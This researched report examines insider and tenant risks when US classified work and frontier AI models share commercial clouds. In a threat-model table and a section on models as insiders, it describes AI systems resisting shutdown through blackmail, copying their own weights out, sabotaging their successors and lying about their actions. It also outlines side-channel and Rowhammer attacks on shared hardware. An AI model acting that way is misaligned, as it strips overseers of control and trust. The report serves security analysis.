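# Insider and tenant risks when government secrets and frontier AI models share commercial clouds

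## What classified work and AI models share in a commercial cloud

Cloud computing means renting computing power and storage over a network from a company that owns the machines. The United States government uses it for work at every level of sensitivity, from public websites to top secret intelligence. Much of it comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centres at global scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The same companies host frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and some of those models now also run on classified networks.

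Some of the security concerns about this arrangement involve parties with a legitimate place in it: other customers of the same cloud, the cloud company's staff and suppliers, the firm that built the model, and the model itself. Any of them could become an insider, meaning a person or system that causes harm through authorised access, knowingly or not. How much harm they could cause depends partly on what the classified work and the AI models share.

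A secret database and a public chatbot do not normally run on the same server. US rules require secret work to run on dedicated hardware, and the networks that carry it have no connection to the public internet. But the two sides still share program code, update procedures, an employer and a chip supplier, which are harder to see than a shared server.

### Servers, regions and tenants

A cloud runs on servers, which are computers that sit in racks by the thousand. The building that houses them is a data centre, and a group of data centres that the cloud company runs as one unit is a region. On each physical server, a program called the hypervisor creates several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Unrelated customers can therefore use the same processor at the same moment, which is a large part of why clouds are cheap. A customer whose workloads run on infrastructure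 that also serves other customers is called a tenant, and the hypervisor is meant to keep each tenant out of the others' memory.

The cloud operator is the company that runs all this, including staff and contractors with administrative access. They work through the management plane, a separate set of systems for starting machines, moving data and installing updates. How much else the operator controls depends on what the tenant buys. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes the Pentagon's rules for commercial clouds, sets out who is responsible for what. A tenant that rents bare infrastructure must secure everything above the hardware, from the operating system to the applications. If the tenant rents a platform, the operator takes over the operating system. If it buys finished software, the operator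 takes over the application as well, and the tenant sets only the policy for its use. A hosted AI model is close to finished software, because the agency sends in text and gets text back, and the operator looks after nearly everything in between.

Security specialists divide the possible damage into three kinds: loss of confidentiality, when someone reads what they should not; loss of integrity, when someone changes what they should not; and loss of availability, when users cannot get access to a system they need. All three apply to AI models as well as databases. A model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights, which the developer's training process has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. To run it, the operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, which calculate a reply to each piece of text. Anyone who copies the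 weights has the model, which mainly harms the developer, while altering them may change how the model behaves, which harms whoever relies on it. In a classified cloud, both the developer and the government have something to protect, because the developer's most valuable file is stored inside the government's secure environment and determines how the model processes the government's secrets.

### Who may share the hardware

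DISA currently sorts data into four impact levels (ILs), set out in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). IL2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information, IL4 and IL5 are for sensitive unclassified information, and IL6 is for classified information up to secret. Each level has a long list of requirements, including a rule about which tenants may share infrastructure.

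Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, lists its ordinary US East and US West regions at IL2, a separate group of regions called GovCloud at IL4 and IL5, and its Secret Region at IL6.

| Setting | Who may use the same physical servers | The building |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial region (IL2) | Anyone the company sells to, including the public | No separation rule |
| Government region for unclassified sensitive data (IL4 and IL5) | At IL4, government bodies at all levels, their contractors and in some cases other commercial customers. At IL5, federal agencies and contractors running systems for them | No separation rule |
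| Classified region (IL6) | Federal agencies with secret networks, and contractors running secret systems for the Pentagon | Must hold approval for classified work |

As the last column shows, DISA's separation rules below IL6 don't cover physical space, so a government region can be in the same building as commercial machines. A Pentagon-only cloud can even count as "virtually on-premises" when it occupies a cage, a room or, at a minimum, locked cabinets inside a commercial data centre, provided its equipment and management systems are dedicated to it and the access controls are strict enough. The IL5 row may change, because DISA has marked that rule as under review.

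In a classified region, agencies share infrastructure with other agencies and sometimes with contractors. DISA accepts "virtual/logical separation" between agencies at IL6, so software alone may divide two agencies' secret workloads on one machine. AWS says its Secret Cloud serves the intelligence community, the Defense Department, civilian agencies and the defence industry, and it now sells a version to cleared companies. Tenant risk therefore remains in a classified region, but it comes from organisations whose people hold clearances rather than from anyone who can open an account. Requiring clearances helps keep strangers out but does less to stop insiders, who already have them.

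The public rules do not cover missions classified above secret. DISA excludes them from its guide and refers readers to the cloud services that the intelligence community approves for itself. When Microsoft announced its Top Secret regions, it cited two intelligence community directives, ICD 503 for the systems and ICD 705 for the buildings. It described the regions as air-gapped, meaning that no network links them to the outside, but did not describe how agencies inside them are kept separate.

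### What stays common after physical separation

The clearest public evidence on shared code is in the Pentagon's own rules, where DISA expects the infrastructure of an IL6 cloud to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial offering. Microsoft likewise says in *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* that it developed Azure Government Secret using the same principles and architecture as its commercial cloud, Azure. Copying gives classified customers software that a far larger market has already tried out, and a fix for one cloud can serve both. But a flaw in the commercial hypervisor is probably also present in the classified copy.

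An attacker on the internet who finds a flaw in a commercial region still has no route to the secret region. Other agencies' users and the operator's employees do have one, so shared code matters most when an insider can exploit its flaws. DISA lists flaws in virtualisation technology and privileged access by the provider's staff among the risks of shared clouds, and concedes that the risk left after mitigation "may or may not be acceptable".

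Management systems differ more between the three settings. In an ordinary region, one set serves every customer. For government regions, DISA tells reviewers to consider how far a cloud's management plane is integrated with the company's corporate network or its general commercial management plane, but says it has no specifics to offer at present. At IL6, processing, storage and management must all take place inside one closed environment. This rules out remote administration from the company's ordinary network, and every update has to cross the boundary. Much of what crosses originates on the commercial side. Microsoft presents this as an advantage, telling customers they can "build low and deploy high", which means developing software at a lower classification and installing it at a higher one. The update path is therefore one of the few regular connections between the commercial and classified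 environments, even where no cable joins them.

The operator's general workforce runs ordinary cloud regions. For government regions, reviewers also check whether the people managing the infrastructure meet US-person restrictions. Microsoft says that cleared US citizens operate Azure Government Secret, but it does not say the same of the engineers who write the code that the region shares with commercial Azure.

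All three settings almost inevitably share suppliers, because no one makes separate frontier AI chips for intelligence agencies. A single service can also depend on several suppliers. DISA gives the example of a software company whose product runs on a second company's cloud inside a third company's data centre, and applies its requirements to all three. AI models add further dependencies on the chips and clouds used to train and run them. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, from February 2026, reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trains its models on Amazon's Trainium chips and has AWS as its leading cloud provider. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips and runs them in its own cloud. xAI, the developer of Grok, had paired with Oracle and trained mostly on Nvidia chips, while OpenAI had Microsoft as its primary cloud partner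 and a newer training partnership with AWS.

At the highest level, classified work and AI models share the company that runs the cloud. AWS holds accreditations from unclassified to top secret, and Microsoft sells four grades of Azure over the same range. Palmer (2025), a Google executive, announced that the company's air-gapped cloud gained IL6 authorisation in May 2025, adding to its existing IL5 and top secret accreditations. However a company separates its regions, the same management sets budgets, hires people and chooses suppliers for all of them.

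The model can itself be a shared layer, even within one agency. Intelligence services divide their secrets into compartments, and an analyst sees only what the job requires. If an agency trained a single model on all its files and gave it to every analyst, "compartmentalization goes out the window", Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, says in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. The documents stay in a separate, access-controlled library, and the system retrieves passages the analyst may see and passes them to the model with the question. The secrets never enter the model's weights, and many such systems erase the exchange when the session ends. The compartments are still only as secure as the library's access rules, and the model still processes every passage it receives.

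### Which models run on classified networks

German recounts that Claude was the first frontier model on classified networks, through a 2024 deal in which the software company Palantir supplied the platform and AWS the cloud. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts of $200 million each. But Defense One reported in February 2026 that Claude was one of only two large generative models that the Pentagon had made available on its classified networks, and the only frontier model. A defence official said this was because Claude was the easiest to deploy on AWS, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's joint cloud programme. The intelligence agencies also used Claude widely.

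That report seems to conflict with Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026), which had declared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 available in the company's Secret and Top Secret clouds on 15 January 2026. Both can be true, because a model can be offered in a classified cloud before the Pentagon has cleared it for its own users. The announcement is poor evidence that anyone was using the model, but it does establish that a commercial company had moved a frontier model into air-gapped regions. Microsoft did not describe how it transferred the files.

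The largest expansion came on 1 May 2026. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle to deploy AI on "IL6 and IL7" networks, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The companies include model developers, cloud operators and a chip maker, and some have more than one of these roles. Anthropic was not included because of a dispute with the Pentagon over the terms on which the military could use Claude. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some companies were still working out their contracts and that the Pentagon gave no date for when the models would be available.

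The Pentagon's published cloud rules do not define IL7. DISA's guide of January 2025 stops at IL6, and the May announcement uses the term IL7 without explaining it. Breaking Defense called it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, wrote instead that IL6 and IL7 networks handle information up to secret. Breaking Defense's reading is more likely, because IL6 already covers information up to secret and Martin's reading would leave IL7 with little purpose. Without a published standard, an outsider cannot tell what separation an IL7 network is supposed to provide between tenants, or between a tenant and the operator.

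### The shortage of chips behind the wall

Because classified cloud regions are physically separate, they cannot borrow spare capacity from commercial regions, and by 2026 they had fallen behind. The newest versions of ChatGPT required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling. A shortage of those chips in classified clouds was keeping the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies from testing or using the models, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a May 2026 New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The agencies ran their classified AI mainly on AWS. As a stopgap, the White House let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos model, which could also run on older chips.

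Agencies could also get around the shortage by working on some problems on their unclassified networks, which use the same internet and commercial data centres as the general public. Former intelligence officials told the newspaper that this could expose classified information, though they reported no case of it. Their reasoning is sound, because a question can reveal what an agency is interested in even when no classified document goes with it. The layers of separation described above do not protect work done outside them.

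To close the gap, the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion and began redirecting $800 million of existing money for faster purchases. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, and that even if it did so immediately, AWS and others would take a long time to build suitable data centres.

There is no public confirmation that Congress has approved the $9 billion chip request. In July 2026, the House Intelligence Committee passed its intelligence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, with AI among its priorities (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*). The Senate's version also cleared its committee (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). Authorisation bills do not supply money. The bill that would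 do so provides nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies together, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. These are committee steps, and the public may never learn whether the request was approved, because much of the intelligence budget is secret. In April 2026, a month before the chip request became known, the government disclosed a total request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, but it is not clear from that figure whether the $9 billion is included.

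On 30 July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the largest AI developers, and the defence contractor Leidos announced a plan to run CoreWeave's cloud inside facilities accredited for classified intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). CoreWeave has the chips and cloud software. Leidos is to handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations, which a commercial cloud company cannot easily do alone. If the plan goes ahead, US intelligence agencies will gain computing capacity, but they will also have to trust the employees and suppliers of two more companies.

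## Threat models: who could do harm, and to what

A threat model describes what an organisation needs to protect, who might harm it, and what access and resources they would have. Engineers draw one up before choosing defences, because a measure that keeps strangers out may not stop an employee with a key. A threat model can identify possible dangers that nobody has planned for, but it cannot show how likely they are.

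### Five actors and three assets

When classified work and AI models depend on the same cloud companies, five kinds of actor start with some legitimate access: another tenant, an insider at the cloud operator, a supplier, the model's developer, and the model itself. In a classified region, another tenant means a different agency or a cleared contractor. Each of the five could harm the government's secrets, the model's weights or the model's behaviour.

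The examples below are hypothetical. One of them involves a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

| Actor | Government secrets | Model weights | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | A contractor's employee reads another agency's files through a flaw in the hypervisor | A tenant copies a model that a different customer is running on the same hardware | A user at one agency puts false documents into a library that a shared model consults |
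| Cloud insider | An administrator copies an agency's database | An administrator copies the weights from storage | A technician installs an altered version of the model |
| Supplier | A repair firm keeps a disk that holds classified files | A flaw in a chip lets other software read the weights | A data seller provides training examples that plant a backdoor |
| Developer | An engineer who comes to fix the model reads the questions analysts have asked it | (The developer already has the weights) | The developer issues an update that makes the model refuse some military tasks |
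| The model | The model tells an analyst something from a compartment the analyst may not enter | The model copies its weights to a machine outside the operator's control | The model spoils the training of its own replacement |

One company can belong in several rows. At Google, which has its own models, chips and cloud, a single employee might have the access of a developer, a supplier and a cloud insider. A foreign intelligence service has no row because it would normally have to work through one of these five actors, for example by bribing an administrator or tampering with a supplier's product. The actor may be unwitting, such as an administrator whose password a spy has stolen.

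### What model integrity means

A model has integrity if the model in use is the one that the agency approved and it has no hidden or unauthorised behaviour. An agency can confirm that it has the right file by comparing the model's weights with the approved copy, but this will not reveal a backdoor that was already there at the time of approval. Finding one requires testing the model or studying its inner workings. The comparison also does not detect changes outside the weights, such as edits to the standing instructions that go to the model with every question.

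Ordinary mistakes are a separate problem. A model that sometimes invents facts is inaccurate, but its integrity is intact if it did the same when the agency tested and approved it.

Integrity is also separate from secrecy. Theft of a model's weights gives an adversary the model but leaves the agency's copy intact, whereas an insider can alter that copy without stealing anything. Integrity matters even when a developer has published the weights, because an agency that installs the model still needs to know that its copy matches the published version and that the published version is sound.

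### RAND's attackers and security levels

The best-known scheme for grading AI security deals only with secrecy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, sets out what it would take to stop different attackers from stealing a frontier model. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level (SL) to match each. A system at SL3, for instance, can probably stop an OC3 attacker.

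| Level | Attackers | Effort comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million. Insiders have less money and expertise but far more access |
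| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with the help of a state |
| 5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists whose knowledge is years ahead of the public's, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's security levels don't address insiders until SL3, even though RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at SL2. At SL3, fewer people can reach the weights, and they must go through software that makes copying difficult. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

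Placing insiders at level 3 fits a disgruntled employee who acts alone, but it fits less well for an employee recruited by a foreign state, who has the state's money and expertise as well as insider access. The recruited employee is the more worrying case for a classified cloud.

RAND also asked its experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method of attack was for each type of attacker. Each score estimates the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the scores are not the odds of losing a model. They also do not measure how often anyone will try, or how well a classified cloud region would resist an attack. Public records cannot supply that information. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced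 state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk. They disagreed widely about supply chains, human spying and side channels (unintended signals, such as timing or power use, that reveal something about a computation). Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Because the experts disagreed so much, RAND's work is better evidence of which attacks to plan for than of how well a given defence would work.

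RAND left out tampering, including the poisoning of training data, so its scheme covers only the weights column in the table of actors and assets. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the scheme to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. It draws on 20 experts and identifies 44 methods of attack, six of them new. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, but an important technique may be short enough to pass on in a casual conversation. The main defence is therefore to divide knowledge into compartments so that few people hold all of it.

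Government secrets are more like these techniques than like weights. A limit on how much data can leave a building would slow the theft of a model, but it would not stop someone from walking out with an informant's name. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that internal AI tools can show compartmented information to unauthorised staff. They call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive" because it sets out what resisting a given attacker would require and leaves each organisation to decide which attackers to prepare for.

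### The SL5 standard

In March 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, a group of engineers and security specialists, published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of what SL5 would require in practice. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Current best practice falls short of SL5, according to the Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

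The draft takes RAND's OC5 attacker as its adversary. Its main use case is an AI company that has almost automated its own research, so it does not deal directly with government tenants in a shared cloud. It goes further than RAND by aiming to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. The assets include the models, the research behind them, the input data (which an attacker could poison) and the outputs (which an attacker could use to imitate the model).

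Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an addition to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. They reprint the official text of each control, fill in its blanks and add guidance for AI. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation choose the actions. Thiergart and colleagues tell organisations to concentrate on operations that involve protected models, and they require a person from the highest personnel tier to take part in any operation on the weights. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. The full version is to build on the requirements for IL6, which should make it easier to apply in classified regions.

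The draft sorts staff into five tiers, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how close they get to the models. Everyone fills in a private version of the government's background questionnaire. The company repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. From SenL-3 upwards, staff must report foreign contacts, and at the top two tiers the company also interviews them and their references. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. The draft expresses doubt that private vetting is enough against the assumed attacker, and suggests that companies may need the government's help. People who work inside a classified region already have government clearances, but the engineers who trained the model elsewhere may not.

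Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a model might sabotage research or copy itself out, and call this "a distinct form of insider threat". They leave measures specific to it for a later version, arguing that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed here. That is reasonable for theft, because a physical limit on outgoing data works no matter who is trying to send it. The argument is less convincing for the model's behaviour, because a model that slants the reports it writes does damage through its normal output, which such a limit would not stop.

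### When the model is the insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the government should not wait to treat misaligned AI models as an insider risk. The memo comes from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. A misaligned model is one whose goals, and therefore actions, differ from what its developer or user intended. US policy treats someone as an insider risk if they have authorised access and could use it to harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". The memo argues that AI models now have such access and are capable of harmful acts, but that programmes for catching insiders do not cover them.

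As evidence of access, the memo cites both the models on IL6 and IL7 networks and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, which had 1.3 million users at the time. By July the platform had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September the Pentagon was opening ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million workers through the platform (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

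But a model with many users does not necessarily have access to much data or many other programs. In April 2026, German described GenAI.mil as a simple chatbot for unclassified work. In September, an official complained in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that GenAI.mil could not get into an inbox or connect to other programs. The official also reported being unable to use it to build agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks by themselves. Pistillo and colleagues say that agents built on GenAI.mil may work with sensitive data at IL5, so access probably varies between users.

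The claim about access is stronger for classified systems. Vincent reports that the military uses commercial models inside Maven, Palantir's software for military operations. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work done with Anthropic's models had moved to other companies' models. Using several vendors makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them, but it also means the Pentagon has to trust more developers and models.

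Most evidence that models can act harmfully comes from laboratory tests. Pistillo and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked information, sabotaged work, tried to copy their own weights and lied about what they had done. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic ran similar simulations on 16 models from several developers, and most showed some tendency to blackmail.

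Researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, and the memo concedes that a model may not act the same way in real use. Anthropic has also reported that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate close to zero. This is a serious objection, but low rates in tests are only partly reassuring. When Anthropic's researchers translated some of the internal activity of two other Claude models into text, the text suggested that the models recognised tests more often than their written answers showed. Outside simulations, OpenAI models caused a real breach during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also points out that making a system more capable may lead to worse results if it has learned the wrong objective.

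The third claim is that the government's insider programmes have a gap. Most of the rules define an insider as a person, so they do not naturally apply to software. Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, lists several bodies that do related work, including the NSA's AI security centre and the Pentagon's AI testing office. In her view, they check whether a model behaves well in general, meets its specification or has been hacked from outside, but none fully considers whether a model that an agency already trusts still deserves that trust. An agency could reply that it already tests its software and limits what each program can reach. If Graves is right, though, the gap exists less because tools are missing than because nobody has the job of using them to reassess trusted models.

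Models do not spy for money or out of resentment, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. WorkOS's *AI agents are an insider-risk problem, not a perimeter-security one* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind review of a million agent runs, which found that most incidents came from overeagerness rather than malice. The official definition of insider risk does not require malice, so Pistillo and colleagues' basic point still holds. But vetting for debts, grievances or foreign contacts will find nothing in a model. Graves notes that investigators can instead pause a model, copy it and examine its internal activity. The risk also differs in scale, because an agency may run many copies of one model, all with the same fault.

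The memo recommends testing models under the conditions in which an agency will use them, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if the first two measures fail. Graves also wants agencies to recheck models periodically, as they do cleared staff, and to track which intelligence reports each model has influenced. She is less worried about blackmail than about a model that leaves out evidence it should have included. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years AI "co-workers" would help the agency's analysts draft key judgments. If one of them proved unreliable, fixing the model would not correct the conclusions that officials had already drawn from its work.

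### Training models on classified data

Until early 2026, AI models could read classified data but not learn from it, according to the technology site The Decoder. MIT Technology Review then reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where companies could train their models on such data. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* includes the magazine's warning that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. Pistillo and colleagues write that Pentagon data has reportedly gone into fine-tuning, a late stage of training, but they do not say that it was classified.

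Training on a document changes a model's weights slightly, while looking the document up leaves them unchanged. The effects of all the training documents mix in the same weights, so no one can easily isolate what the model learned from a particular report and restrict access to it.

This matters most when the model's users have different clearances. A document library can apply access rules to each analyst, but a model trained on the documents contains the same information for every user. German gives an example from the former CIA analyst Brian Raymond, in which an analyst working on Iraq asks the model for the real names of agents in some part of Asia. German warns that the right prompts could draw out the contents of any file used in training. That is probably too strong, because models do not retain every document in full, but an agency would struggle to know in advance which facts the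 model had retained.

An agency could limit the model to people cleared for everything in its training data, but then few analysts could use it. The agency could also train a separate model for each compartment, but that would cost more and lose the connections between files that make training attractive. In German's article, Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, says, "Feed it enough, it knows too much," and adds that a model given too little cannot do its job.

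The reported safeguards mostly address risks from the companies. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, that company staff would need clearances to access it, and that a trial with unclassified data would come first. The military models would also be separate from the companies' other versions, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Separate versions should help keep secrets out of commercial products, and clearances reduce the risk from company staff without removing it. The trial is meant to measure how well the models perform, not how much they reveal. None of these measures would prevent one cleared user from learning another's secrets through the model.

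Training on secrets would also fill the one empty cell in the table of actors and assets, left blank because a developer cannot steal weights it already owns. A model trained on classified files would contain the government's information as well as the company's work, so anyone who copied the weights, including the developer's own staff, might be taking state secrets.

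## Laboratory experiments on leaks between tenants

A tenant can learn about another tenant's work without opening any of its files. When two tenants use one machine, they compete for the same hardware, and each can detect the other's activity from how quickly that hardware responds. Researchers have been measuring such leaks in clouds since 2009. They usually act as both attacker and victim, on machines they own or rent, so their experiments show what an attacker could do under particular conditions, but not how often such attacks happen.

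### How tenants affect each other

A hypervisor separates tenants mainly by controlling which memory each can use. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) explains that each virtual machine has its own table linking the addresses it uses to physical locations in the server's memory. These tables do not divide up the processor's internal parts, and *A Lightweight Isolation Mechanism for Secure Branch Predictors* (2020) traces a family of leaks to the way modern processors share those parts.

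One part that tenants share is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When one tenant's work pushes another's data out of the cache, the second tenant has to fetch it again from slower main memory. From the delays, the second tenant can tell which parts of memory the first was using. If the first tenant's memory use depends on a secret, such as an encryption key, the second tenant can learn part of that secret.

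Speculative execution causes a more serious leak. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. A component called the branch predictor makes these predictions based on code that ran earlier, which may be another tenant's. An attacker can therefore influence which instructions the processor wrongly starts while running someone else's program, then work out from the traces what data it handled.

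Main memory has a different weakness, called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and rapidly reading one row of cells over and over can drain charge from the next row until a bit flips from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. Rowhammer lets an attacker change data, so it threatens integrity as well as secrecy.

In AI systems, information can also leak through the links between graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. A big model runs on several GPUs, which constantly exchange data over these links. Heavy traffic from one program can slow another's, and built-in counters record how much data has passed.

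Researchers distinguish side channels, in which the victim leaks information unintentionally, from covert channels, in which a program that already has the secret deliberately sends it to an accomplice. Covert channels can get data past a barrier, but their speeds are a poor guide to what a spy could learn from an unwitting tenant.

### From Amazon's cloud to Spectre

In 2009, Ristenpart, Tromer, Shacham and Savage published the first well-known study of leaks between tenants in a commercial cloud. They rented virtual machines from Amazon and tried to get them placed on the same physical servers as chosen targets. They succeeded in about 40% of attempts, for a few dollars each, and could then detect some of their neighbours' activity.

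At first, attackers mostly had to infer secrets from timing. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in speculative execution that let a program read memory it was not authorized to access. Meltdown mainly affected Intel processors, while Spectre affected almost every modern design. Manufacturers issued fixes and redesigned later chips, but researchers kept finding gaps in the fixes. *CacheOut* (2020), for example, reports leaks on Intel processors both from the hypervisor and between virtual machines that shared a processor core.

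### VMScape and the branch predictor

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, a Spectre-type attack that starts from an ordinary virtual machine of the kind any cloud customer has. In many earlier attacks on virtualised servers, researchers assumed that the attacker had already installed malicious software on the host. The security company Kaspersky says this assumption makes little practical sense because such a server is already compromised.

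The researchers used a server with an AMD Zen 4 processor, running KVM and QEMU in their default configuration. These two widely used open-source programs together act as the hypervisor. According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second and obtained a disk-encryption key within 1,092 seconds, about 18 minutes. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, so most of that time must have been spent finding the key. The data came from the host's own software, not directly from another tenant, but that software can hold secrets that protect a tenant's disks.

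The team reported the flaw in June 2025, and the main versions of Linux now include a fix that clears the branch predictor before QEMU runs. By default, Linux clears it only after a potentially malicious virtual machine has used the processor, according to *VMSCAPE* in the Linux kernel documentation. Servers that run two tasks at once on each core may need another setting for complete protection.

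The fix seems to have little effect on performance. The researchers' abstract, reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, calls the effect minimal in common scenarios, and Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*, a less authoritative source, puts the slowdown at about 1%. Intel wrote in *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) that measures it had already recommended would work. AMD's notice, which the server maker MiTAC Computing repeats in its *Security Center*, lists five generations of its Zen processors as potentially affected. The researchers did not establish whether other hypervisors, such as Microsoft's Hyper-V, were vulnerable, but they told SecurityWeek that they trusted the vendors to have applied suitable fixes.

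*Training Solo*, a paper from the VUSec security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes faster attacks, which read the memory of the operating system's core on recent Intel processors at up to 17 kilobytes a second. That speed applies to a program attacking the operating system it runs on, but the group also found two hardware flaws that reopen leaks between virtual machines and from the host to a virtual machine.

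### Damaging a model through its memory

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) made the first successful Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, the Nvidia A6000, which is common in workstations and also available in clouds. They assumed that attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU and that error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single wrong bits, was off. The attacker needed only an ordinary user's privileges, but had to get the victim's data into a weak part of the memory.

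The attack produced only eight bit flips across the four sections of memory tested. One flip was enough to cut a model's accuracy by between 56% and 80%, depending on which of five image-recognition models the team used. A single flip can do this much damage because the models stored numbers in a 16-bit format in which one bit helps set the number's scale. Flipping that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and overwhelms the others in the calculation.

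Comparing a model's stored weights with the approved copy would not detect this kind of damage, because the stored file stays intact while the copy in the GPU's memory is wrong. Reloading the model would repair it. An accuracy loss of that size is easy to notice, so the experiment is better evidence that an attacker could sabotage a model than that one could manipulate it subtly. Lin and colleagues did not test a language model.

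The team reported the problem to Nvidia in January 2025 and later to the major cloud companies. Nvidia confirmed it and recommended turning on ECC, which takes up 6.25% of the card's memory and can slow the card down. Some cloud companies let customers switch ECC off.

That advice held for about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested four Nvidia workstation GPUs and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte with ECC off, up to 23,500 times as many as in the first experiment. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same small group of bits, and ECC cannot repair them. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stops all work on the GPU until someone resets it, and recovery on a cloud system takes up to 20 minutes. The team also used the flips to give an ordinary program full control of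 the machine.

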